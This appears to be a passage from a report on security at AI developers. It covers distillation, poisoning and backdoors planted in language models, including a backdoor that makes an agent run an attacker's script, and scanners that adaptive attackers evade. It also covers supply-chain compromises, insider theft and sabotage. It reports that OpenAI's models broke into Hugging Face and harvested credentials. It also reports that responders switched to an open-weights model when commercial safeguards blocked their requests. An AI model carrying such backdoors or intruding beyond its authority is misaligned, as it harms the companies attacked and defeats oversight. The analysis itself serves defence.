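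The agencies' other recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data are less useful. This could easily harm honest customers. Suppose a developer has a million customers, including 100 distillers, and a detector that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers, so more than 99% of the customers receiving worse answers would be honest. To use this method safely, a developer would need a far more accurate detector or a second check on each flagged account.

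Stealing a model by distillation may produce a weaker imitation, and Google DeepMind's researchers point out that the model's refusals to answer dangerous questions may prevent a distiller from copying its most dangerous abilities. Someone who steals the weights gets everything the model can do and can train the refusals away. A developer mainly worried about dangerous misuse should therefore protect the weights first. If the main worry is losing a commercial lead, distillation may be the greater threat, because anyone with a subscription can attempt it.

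## Poisoned data, models and software in the AI pipeline

An attacker who wants to corrupt a model rather than copy it may not need to break in. Baseline controls stop people from changing a system without permission, but poisoned material often comes in with permission because the developer's own staff and software fetch it.

The Cyber Essentials controls do little to stop a poisoned web page from entering the training data. Firewalls and patches do not block it, anti-malware software does not flag plain text, and the developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages, is authorised to add pages to the training data. The developer may also record a hash of the page, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Checking the hash when training starts confirms that the page has not changed since the crawler collected it, but does not detect poison that was already there.

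Attackers can also poison the models a developer downloads or the software packages its training code depends on. Ordinary controls are more useful against these two routes because the attacker usually needs to run code on one of the developer's machines, which those controls are largely meant to prevent.

### Poisoned training data

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale datasets was already practical. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors, mentions two of their inexpensive methods. "Split-view" poisoning works on datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. The attacker takes over an address after the list's makers have checked it, so everyone who downloads the dataset later gets different content. In "frontrunning", the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a scheduled copy of it, so the copy includes the edit even if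 volunteers soon reverse it. Including a hash of every original file in the list defeats split-view poisoning but not frontrunning, because the copy itself contains the edit.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites Carlini's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models. The study, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, suggests that an attacker needs to poison far less data than that.

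Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For this model, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used.

They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The models were meant to write gibberish after a fixed trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens.

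With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the 13-billion-parameter model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, or about one token in 600,000, for the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. They considered an increase of 50 a successful attack, and with 250 documents every model's increase exceeded 200.

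This weakens filtering as a defense. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who wants 250 to get through has to publish about 25,000, which is far fewer than 155,000. A developer could easily remove near-identical copies, but the attacker can use a language model to vary them.

The backdoor in these pretraining experiments only made models produce gibberish, which would embarrass a developer but give the attacker little else. Souly and colleagues inserted the documents directly into the training data, so they did not measure how many would survive a real developer's collection and filtering. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened as training on clean text continued.

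They found a more harmful effect in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers usually get fine-tuning data from their own staff and contractors, so access control and supplier checks can keep many attackers out at this stage.

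### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) described a much more dangerous backdoor. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as a command-line agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. When a user's request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", the backdoored agent was supposed to download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker could change the script at any time without modifying the model again.

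Given 32 attempts at each test request, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion model. The 92.7% figure implies an average chance of at least about 8% on any single attempt. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also scored as well as clean models on ordinary tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest), so a developer who tested only general ability would see nothing unusual.

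The attack was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker had to plant in something the agent would read. The 4-billion-parameter model then ran the command for 10.5% of requests, and for 1.4% in a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents. The 250 documents in the earlier study therefore aren't a good guide to how many an attacker needs for a complicated behaviour. Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate.

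It is also unclear how the results apply to leading models. The attack worked better on larger models, but all three models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones did not have to learn the backdoor from a smaller share of poisoned text. Even the largest was far smaller than leading developers' models. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to check.

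The most successful poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, as if describing how some software works. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent, which a filter could spot more easily, reached only 3.2% on the same test. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Graf and colleagues found that poisoned content can get through realistic web-crawling pipelines. They recommend recording where training documents come from and favouring trusted sources, although trusted sources alone are unlikely to supply enough text for a large model.

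They consider limits on what the agent can do more practical. An agent that runs in a sealed environment with no internet connection cannot download the attacker's script, whatever its training taught it. This is the rule of least privilege, which Cyber Essentials already applies to people's accounts. Applying it to agents would protect developers even from poisoning they haven't detected, but only when the backdoor ends in a forbidden action. Permissions would not stop a poisoned coding assistant from writing insecure code.

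### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Developers can try to detect poisoning they failed to prevent. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on models memorising some of their poisoned examples. It prompts a model to produce text freely, looks for strings that keep recurring, and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

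The scanner is much less promising when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to text expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. To test the scanner's premise, the researchers let the backdoored model write 512 texts freely. Only one was related to the backdoor, and although it concerned Harry Potter, it would not have triggered the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, so the result is evidence against its premise but doesn't measure how often the scanner fails.

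Another method searches the weights for the trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small fine-tuned models. When attackers knew how the method worked and adapted to it, it found no part of the trigger in 16 cases, and the adaptation did not make the backdoor less effective. The second result is probably more relevant, because anyone capable of poisoning a leading model may well read the same research.

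Developers can also try to detect when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, distinguished models that were about to misbehave from those that were not, with scores above 99%. Researchers had planted the backdoors in those experiments themselves, and probes that detect them may miss backdoors built by someone else.

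A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. A checklist could still reasonably require a scan, since scanning takes little effort and would catch careless attackers, much as antivirus software does.

### Model files that run code

Downloading someone else's model also carries a more ordinary risk, because some file formats can store instructions that run when a program loads the file. The best known is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Loading a malicious pickle file can give an attacker the same access as the person who loaded it, before the model produces any output.

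*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how the most popular machine-learning tools save and load models. The table shows some of its main results.

| How the user saves or loads the model | Can loading it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|
| PyTorch, whole model | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow's standard format | Yes, by design |
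| Keras, "safe mode" on | Supposedly not, but the researchers found ways to do it |
| PyTorch, weights only | Restricted; the user supplies the model's structure separately |
| ONNX | Restricted to a set list of mathematical operations |

The researchers found six previously unknown flaws that let an attacker's code run, all in tools that advertise secure loading. Patching helps once the makers have fixed such flaws, but avoiding formats that can store code is safer, and a baseline could easily require it. Cyber Essentials comes close by telling organisations to disable features that run files without the user's permission, but an assessor is unlikely to think of a model file as something that runs.

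The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that labels such as "safe mode" led people to trust settings that were not safe. A self-assessment questionnaire has the same weakness, because a developer could truthfully answer that it uses the secure setting even if that setting is not safe.

Sites that host models try to catch malicious files before anyone downloads them. Hugging Face, which had more than 2.1 million models when Digregorio and colleagues studied it, scans every upload for malware and lists the suspicious components in pickle files. It also uses scanners from two outside companies. Kaggle, another large host, does not publicly document any such scans.

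Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a security firm, reports that scanning did not stop a fake OpenAI repository from reaching the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, with about 244,000 downloads before its removal. The repository installed a program on Windows computers that stole browser sessions, VPN settings and the keys that engineers use to log in to servers. MFA gives little protection against stolen sessions, because the user has already passed the second check. Anti-malware software on the laptop might have caught the program. The number of victims is unknown but probably well below the number of downloads, since many may have been automated.

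A digital signature would have helped only users who checked it. A valid signature shows that a file came from whoever holds a particular key and hasn't been changed since. Someone who expected OpenAI's signature would have noticed that it was missing. But a signature doesn't show how the model behaves. If a developer unknowingly trained a model on poisoned web pages and then signed it, the signature would still be valid.

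Scanning has a similar limit. It can find code hidden in a model file, but a backdoor learned in training is part of the weights, and nothing distinguishes those weights from the rest. A company that downloads a model can use scanning and signing to rule out malicious code and impostors, but it still has to trust whoever trained the model.

### Compromised software packages

AI developers write most of their training code in Python and install much of the rest from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. Attackers who compromise a popular package get their code onto the computers of everyone who installs the compromised version. The developer's security controls are unlikely to flag it, because the package's name is familiar and the download is routine.

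In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular AI library for analysing images. They got into the project's automated build system through a previously reported flaw (Schneier, *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*) and added code that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner. Users noticed because their processors were running at 100% and the published package didn't match the source code (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). A few days later, the attackers published two more malicious versions using an access token that the project no longer needed but had not cancelled.

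The incident is a good test of signing, because Ultralytics published its packages with signed records of how each one was built. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the first malicious versions had valid records, since the project's real build system had produced them. The later versions had none, because the attackers used the token to bypass that system. Software that rejected packages without a record would have blocked the second attack but accepted the first. The records still helped investigators quickly work out where the first attack must have taken place.

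Fixing the known flaw and cancelling the unused token would probably have prevented both attacks. These are standard baseline measures, equivalent to prompt patching and removing old accounts. But the Ultralytics project was responsible for them, so an AI developer that installed the library could have passed its own audit without anyone checking whether they had been done.

The best documented compromise of 2026 involved LiteLLM, a package that lets software send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces it to an attack five days earlier on Trivy, a tool that scans for known security flaws. That attack exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM, which the attackers used on 24 March to release two malicious versions. They gained access because of a vulnerability scanner, and running one is the sort of measure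 that checklists recommend.

The malicious versions collected passwords and keys from any machine that installed them, including cloud logins and the secrets of Kubernetes, a system that runs software across clusters of servers. An attacker with credentials like these might be able to reach a training cluster without having to get past any other defence. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, during which users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

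The damage could easily have been worse. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* explains that people found the malware because a bug in it crashed users' computers. Users install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, so if the attack had gone unnoticed for a week, the malicious versions could have been installed 6 to 10 million times, though many of those would have been repeat installations on the same systems.

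Several controls would have helped:

- A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package that a project uses. An organisation with a lock file would have kept its older, clean version of LiteLLM. The file does not help if someone updates it while a malicious version is available.
- A cooldown tells the installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old. That is 28 times as long as the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available.
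- Trusted publishing replaces permanent access tokens with ones that expire quickly, so that a stolen token soon becomes useless. LiteLLM has since adopted it.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, says that trusted publishing removes this attack vector "entirely". That is fair for stolen permanent tokens, but attackers published the first malicious Ultralytics versions through a trusted publisher after compromising the build system behind it. PyPI has also required MFA for publishing since the start of 2024, but this prevented neither attack because neither involved an ordinary login.

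Cooldowns also conflict with the strong evidence for fast patching. A three-day wait fits within the 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows but uses up the whole deadline that CISA sets for the most urgent flaws. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, avoid the conflict by skipping the wait for security fixes. Cooldowns also work only if somebody finds the malware during the wait, and the people who found the LiteLLM malware had installed it straight away. If everyone waited three days, discovery would depend on the researchers who scan new releases, and they might miss malware subtler than a program that crashes the computer.

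In July 2026, PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026). Before that, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old version that thousands of projects trusted, though PyPI knows of no case where anyone did so. Projects that recorded version numbers without hashes would have been the most exposed.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

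OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 through a dataset hosted on the site. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the campaign to 9 to 13 July, and *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that the models spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers by exploiting two weaknesses in how the site automatically processes uploaded datasets. The intruder then gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use.

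The dataset in this case let the intruder run code without anyone training on it. It arrived the same way as poisoned training data, because anyone may upload a dataset to Hugging Face and the site is supposed to process it. MFA was irrelevant to the entry because the intruder needed no password. The usual patching rule would not have helped either, because it concerns updates from a vendor and the weaknesses were in Hugging Face's own handling of datasets.

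Hardening would have closed both ways of running code. Hugging Face has since closed them, and could have done so earlier if it had decided that datasets should not be able to run code. Rapid7 draws a similar lesson from the incident, advising companies to assume that any outside dataset or model may be malicious and to give the servers that process them as few permissions as possible. Such limits might not have kept the intruder out, but they would have left it fewer credentials to collect.

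Hugging Face noticed the attack through its monitoring systems, which collect security alerts and use a language model to help separate the serious ones from the rest. Several alerts together revealed the intrusion, and nothing in Cyber Essentials would have raised them. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen over the weekend of the attack.

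Logs were also essential to the clean-up. Staff used AI agents to review more than 17,000 logged actions by the intruder, and finished in hours what would normally take days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so they switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that they could run on their own servers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. No established baseline is likely to include this preparation yet, but it takes little effort compared with losing days during an attack.

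Thousands of developers build on models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who could alter them might poison many companies' products at once. Hugging Face verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. For public models and datasets, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. A stronger assurance would be difficult to give for more than two million models. Anyone who downloaded a model before 9 July can compare its hash with that of the current copy. If the hashes match, the file has not been altered since the download.

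## Insiders with access to training infrastructure

Baseline controls mostly keep unauthorised people out of a system. Insiders already have access, either as authorised staff who misuse it or as attackers who have taken over an authorised staff member's account. Recent AI security standards also count AI agents as possible insiders, because developers give them access to internal systems much as they do staff.

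### Why researchers need so much access

Developers tend to give research teams wide access to the cluster, the code and the checkpoints, because asking permission at each step would slow their work badly. Training runs often go wrong. If a model's error suddenly rises halfway through a run, an engineer may need to read the logs, inspect the data the model had just seen, load an earlier checkpoint, change the code and restart. A researcher with a new idea may have to change the model's structure, the data processing and the code that spreads work across processors in one afternoon. People who study a model's inner workings need the weights.

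*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research know-how, notes that new training methods often require broad access within a research team, and that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people involved. If one employee in 1,000 would steal or sabotage something given the chance, there is about a 26% chance that a group of 300 people with access to the checkpoints includes at least one such person, compared with about 2% for a group of 20.

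### What baseline controls do about misused access

Insider incidents take several forms, and the usual controls work better against some than others:

- **Theft.** An employee copies weights, code or documents that the job allows them to open.
- **Sabotage.** An employee damages a training run by changing its code, data or checkpoints. Permission to alter files matters more here than permission to read them.
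- **Recruitment by outsiders.** A rival company, criminal group or intelligence service pays, threatens or persuades an employee, or gets its own candidate hired. The copying looks the same as in any other theft, but the outsider may supply money, equipment and advice on avoiding detection.
- **Stolen accounts.** An outsider logs in as an employee. MFA helps only in this case, and the account may start behaving in ways that its owner never did.

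Least privilege, the rule that people get only the access their job requires, limits how much one person can take or damage, but it doesn't stop them from misusing the access they have. Logging records what they did, which helps only if someone reads the log or the employee fears that someone will. Offboarding procedures close accounts on an employee's last day, but someone who plans to resign can steal files before giving notice.

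### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics chips run efficiently in its data centres. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the trial judge upheld the theft convictions but overturned the espionage convictions, because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

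The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarises trial evidence showing that Ding took more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. The original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes Google's security in unusual detail, and most of the controls a checklist would require were in place.

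| Control at Google | What happened |
|---|---|
| Two-factor login and checks on each device | Ding used his own account and his Google laptop |
| Access to the secrets only for staff whose work involved them | Ding's work involved them |
| Monitoring and logging of certain file transfers | The logs recorded the uploads, but nobody acted on them for over a year |
| Badge records, compared with login locations | A colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was in China |
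| Confidentiality agreement and security training | Ding signed the agreement and broke it |

Prosecutors had a reason to describe these controls generously, because US law protects trade secrets only if their owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret. But the controls are specific, and few companies have all of them.

According to the indictment, Ding made the first upload on 21 May 2022. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors say that this helped him evade immediate detection, probably because software that tracks confidential files can lose track of text copied into a new file. A later indictment listed more than 1,000 files, according to the Department of Justice. If each upload had had an independent 1% chance of prompting an investigation, the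 chance of none of 1,000 uploads prompting one would be about 1 in 23,000. So either Ding's method set off almost no alarms, or Google's analysts did not think the alarms were serious.

Google first detected an upload by Ding on or soon after 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a different personal account. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

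Google's logs already contained a record of those uploads, and a search on 8 December would probably have found it three weeks earlier. In the meantime, according to the trial evidence, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, after he had signed the statement and less than two weeks before he resigned. Google would have passed a checklist that asks whether a company keeps logs. It would be more useful to require companies to search an employee's full history as soon as they catch the employee moving confidential files.

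Offboarding procedures came too late to stop the main uploads, which Ding had finished almost eight months before he resigned. The FBI searched his home or belongings on 6 January 2024, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet it went unnoticed for over a year at one of the world's best-defended companies, and a more organised thief might have taken more. The limits on outgoing data that protect weights would have done little to stop it, since 2,000 pages of plain text come to perhaps 6 megabytes. Sending that much would take 15 hours even at 400 kilobytes per hour, the strictest limit discussed earlier.

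It is less clear whether outsiders recruited Ding. He had already begun the uploads when a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer around June 2022, at about $14,800 a month. He may have been looking for a buyer, or already talking to one.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The case has not come to trial, so these claims are allegations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder with encrypted contents on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days.

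The relevant control is physical access to the room, which larger baselines cover but Cyber Essentials does not. The engineer was not authorized to enter, but evidently got in anyway. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera at the time. OpenAI added one, and according to the FBI it filmed the engineer coming in and checking behind the television. Blocking unknown USB devices, a common hardening measure, would not have helped if the recorder used the port only for power.

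Staff found the device before other records pointed to a suspect. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed the engineer near the room about six times in September. The complaint also says he had repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. None of these questions is suspicious on its own, since anyone who organises meetings asks them. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to trace the device and has no sign that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

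Prosecutors have suggested a foreign connection. When a judge first refused him bail, they cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). But the defence says prosecutors have since admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which cites CNBC. The judge released him on a $1 million bond in late November. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they have asked for him to return to custody. The case is not yet evidence that a state recruits staff at AI developers, though it shows that an eavesdropper needs little equipment.

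### Sabotaged training at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said the interference did not affect its commercial products or large language models, and that online rumours of damage involving 8,000 processors and tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. Chinese state media reported that ByteDance sued the intern in November for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing the intern of tampering with code.

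At an assumed price of $2 per processor per hour, $1.1 million pays for 1,000 processors for about 23 days, or 8,000 processors for about three days. The claim is therefore consistent with weeks of wasted work by one research team, and is much smaller than rumoured.

Least privilege was the relevant checklist item, because an intern should rarely need to change code or checkpoints that other people's training runs depend on. ByteDance did not explain in its announcement what permissions the intern had or how it discovered the interference, so outsiders cannot tell whether a control was missing or the intern got around it. Preventing sabotage also requires different permission limits than preventing theft, so a rule that kept the intern from copying files out of the company would not have stopped the interference.

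Sabotage is hard to detect because training runs often fail for innocent reasons. If 10% of a team's runs normally crash and a saboteur raises this to 15%, the team would need to compare about 680 runs from before the sabotage with 680 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically. A saboteur who slightly worsens results without causing crashes would be even harder to detect. More practical measures include requiring a colleague to approve changes to shared training code, and recording exactly which code and data each run used so that staff can repeat a suspicious run with a clean copy. These measures also help against ordinary bugs, so they are easier to justify to researchers.

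### Know-how that leaves in a conversation

Ding took documents, but much of what a rival would want is in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Their report cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned a year's worth of new methods could reach the same performance with about 35% of the computing power.

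Stolen weights work immediately, whereas a stolen method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to apply it. But that person can use it in every later model. Some of the most valuable methods are also simple enough to explain in a phone call. The report's example is the attention mechanism behind today's language models. Encryption, output limits and file controls don't stop an insider from passing on such an idea.

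The report lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Most come from RAND's 2024 study of weights, and six are new:

- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a deployed model leaks insights.

Twenty experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for attackers of different abilities. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. They consistently treated human intelligence, such as bribery, seduction and placing a candidate in a job, as the most important category. They also considered leaks through former employees feasible even for amateurs. These ratings are informed opinions rather than counts of incidents, and experts on espionage may have more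 reason than most to rate human intelligence highly. Still, the known cases fit this view better than the view that most of the danger comes from hacking.

RAND proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five groups of attackers as its security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table lists the measures most relevant to insiders.

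| Level | Measures against insiders | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Few new ones; monitoring software on important computers | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures, security training, protection for whistleblowers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Behavioural monitoring, screening of new staff, formal compartments, limits on copying and screenshots, no personal devices | Noticeable |
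| ISL4 | Two people for access to the most sensitive insights, travel rules, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays | Likely to change how the organisation works |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly living on site | Severe |

The main idea is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so even a planted employee can reach only one area. However, strict compartments interfere with research, which advances partly by combining ideas from different areas.

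ISL3's limits on copying and screenshots address the method Ding used, though they would not stop someone from photographing a screen or remembering what was on it. Similarly, leaver procedures can close a researcher's accounts, and an employer can threaten to sue under a confidentiality agreement, but the researcher still knows what worked. Most leading US developers are based in California, where employers generally cannot legally bar departing employees from joining a competitor.

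RAND's report deals almost entirely with theft, so even a developer that met ISL4 could be vulnerable to an intern who tampers with training runs, unless it also controlled who can change the code.

### Two-person approval and narrow interfaces

Requiring a second person to approve a sensitive action, such as copying a full set of weights, means that a thief needs an accomplice or, more realistically, a careless colleague. Among the 20 people in the earlier example, the chance that at least one was malicious was 2%, and the chance that at least two were was only about 0.02%. But if approvers let through 30% of improper requests without checking them, the risk falls only from 2% to about 0.6%. This can happen because colleagues do favours for each other without knowing what they are helping with, as the employee who scanned Ding's badge did.

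The best-known use of the two-person rule is for US nuclear weapons, which nobody may handle alone. No US nuclear weapon is known to have been stolen, but guards, locks and the difficulty of selling one also contribute to that record. The US National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied large numbers of classified files in 2013. The announcement shows that a well-resourced agency thought it had been missing this control, but it doesn't measure how well the rule works.

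Two-person approval takes little staff time for rare actions but a lot for common ones. If 300 researchers each needed approval five times a week, and each request took a colleague ten minutes, approvals would take 250 hours a week, equivalent to about six full-time jobs. Researchers would also lose time waiting. If the rule applied only to full copies of the weights, approvals might take an hour a week.

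RAND recommends narrow interfaces to model weights at SL3. These let researchers run experiments without copying the weights, so fewer actions need approval. They are also the control most clearly suited to preventing insider theft, because they limit what people can take, whatever their motives. They do little against sabotage unless they also restrict what researchers can change, and they don't stop an insider from leaking a method from memory.

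### Behavioural monitoring and vetting

Monitoring software learns how each employee usually behaves and flags unusual activity, such as downloads at odd hours. Some of the better evidence that monitoring deters misconduct comes from restaurants. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed software that flags suspicious transactions by waiters. The owners introduced it at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those that didn't yet. Identifiable theft fell by about a fifth, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour rather than because dishonest staff left.

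A waiter who steals small sums every week has reason to stop when watched because he expects to keep the job, but an engineer who plans to steal once and leave the country has less to lose. Monitoring also relies on a baseline of normal behaviour, and Ding's uploads, which averaged about three files a day for almost a year, might have become part of his.

People often notice what software misses. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 study of 1,921 cases of workplace fraud, 43% came to light through a tip, more than three times as many as through any other method. The study covers only discovered frauds, so it does not measure how many went undetected. Google's decisive information about Ding also concerned his business in Beijing, which file transfer records would not have shown.

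Vetting tries to identify risky people before they get access. In its 2003 review of the polygraph, the US National Research Council calculated how a fairly accurate test would perform on 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 innocent people. A test set to flag only about 40 innocent people would miss eight of the 10 spies. The same arithmetic applies to behavioural monitoring because malicious insiders are also rare. A flag is therefore a reason to check an employee's records, but almost never enough to accuse them.

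Vetting at hiring is also limited because people change. Google hired Ding three years before his first upload. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests after he began spying for the Soviet Union. Continuous checks would address this but intrude more on employees' lives.

Two prosecutions are a poor basis for screening staff by nationality, even though both Ding and the OpenAI engineer are foreign nationals. The FBI describes protecting US technology from foreign threats as one of its highest counterintelligence priorities, so cases with a foreign connection are more likely to reach a court and the news. Screening by nationality would also exclude many of the best AI researchers, risk breaking discrimination law and miss any local insider whom a rival had bribed.

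RAND's experts agreed that monitoring and vetting are important but disagreed sharply about whether the benefits of the strictest measures outweigh their drawbacks, though each side generally acknowledged the other's concern. Rules on travel, relationships and social media affect people's lives outside work, and researchers who dislike them can easily find another job. They would then take their knowledge to a competitor, which the rules are supposed to prevent.

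Heavy monitoring may also discourage the tips that catch so many insiders, because employees who believe the company watches everything they write may be less willing to raise a concern about a colleague or the company itself. RAND places whistleblower protection at ISL2, a level below behavioural monitoring, and developers would do well to put that protection in place first.

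## Checklists written for AI systems

Cyber Essentials has no requirements for training data or for customers who distil a model, and it treats model weights like any other file. Since 2025, several organisations have published or started work on lists that try to fill these gaps. Some apply to any company that uses AI and add little that would stop a determined thief, while others apply to a handful of developers and would change how they build data centres and hire staff.

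### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is adapting its large control catalogue, SP 800-53, to AI through overlays, which are sets of additions and changes for one kind of system. An organisation that already uses a NIST baseline would then need to add only what AI requires. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
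- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- security controls for AI developers.

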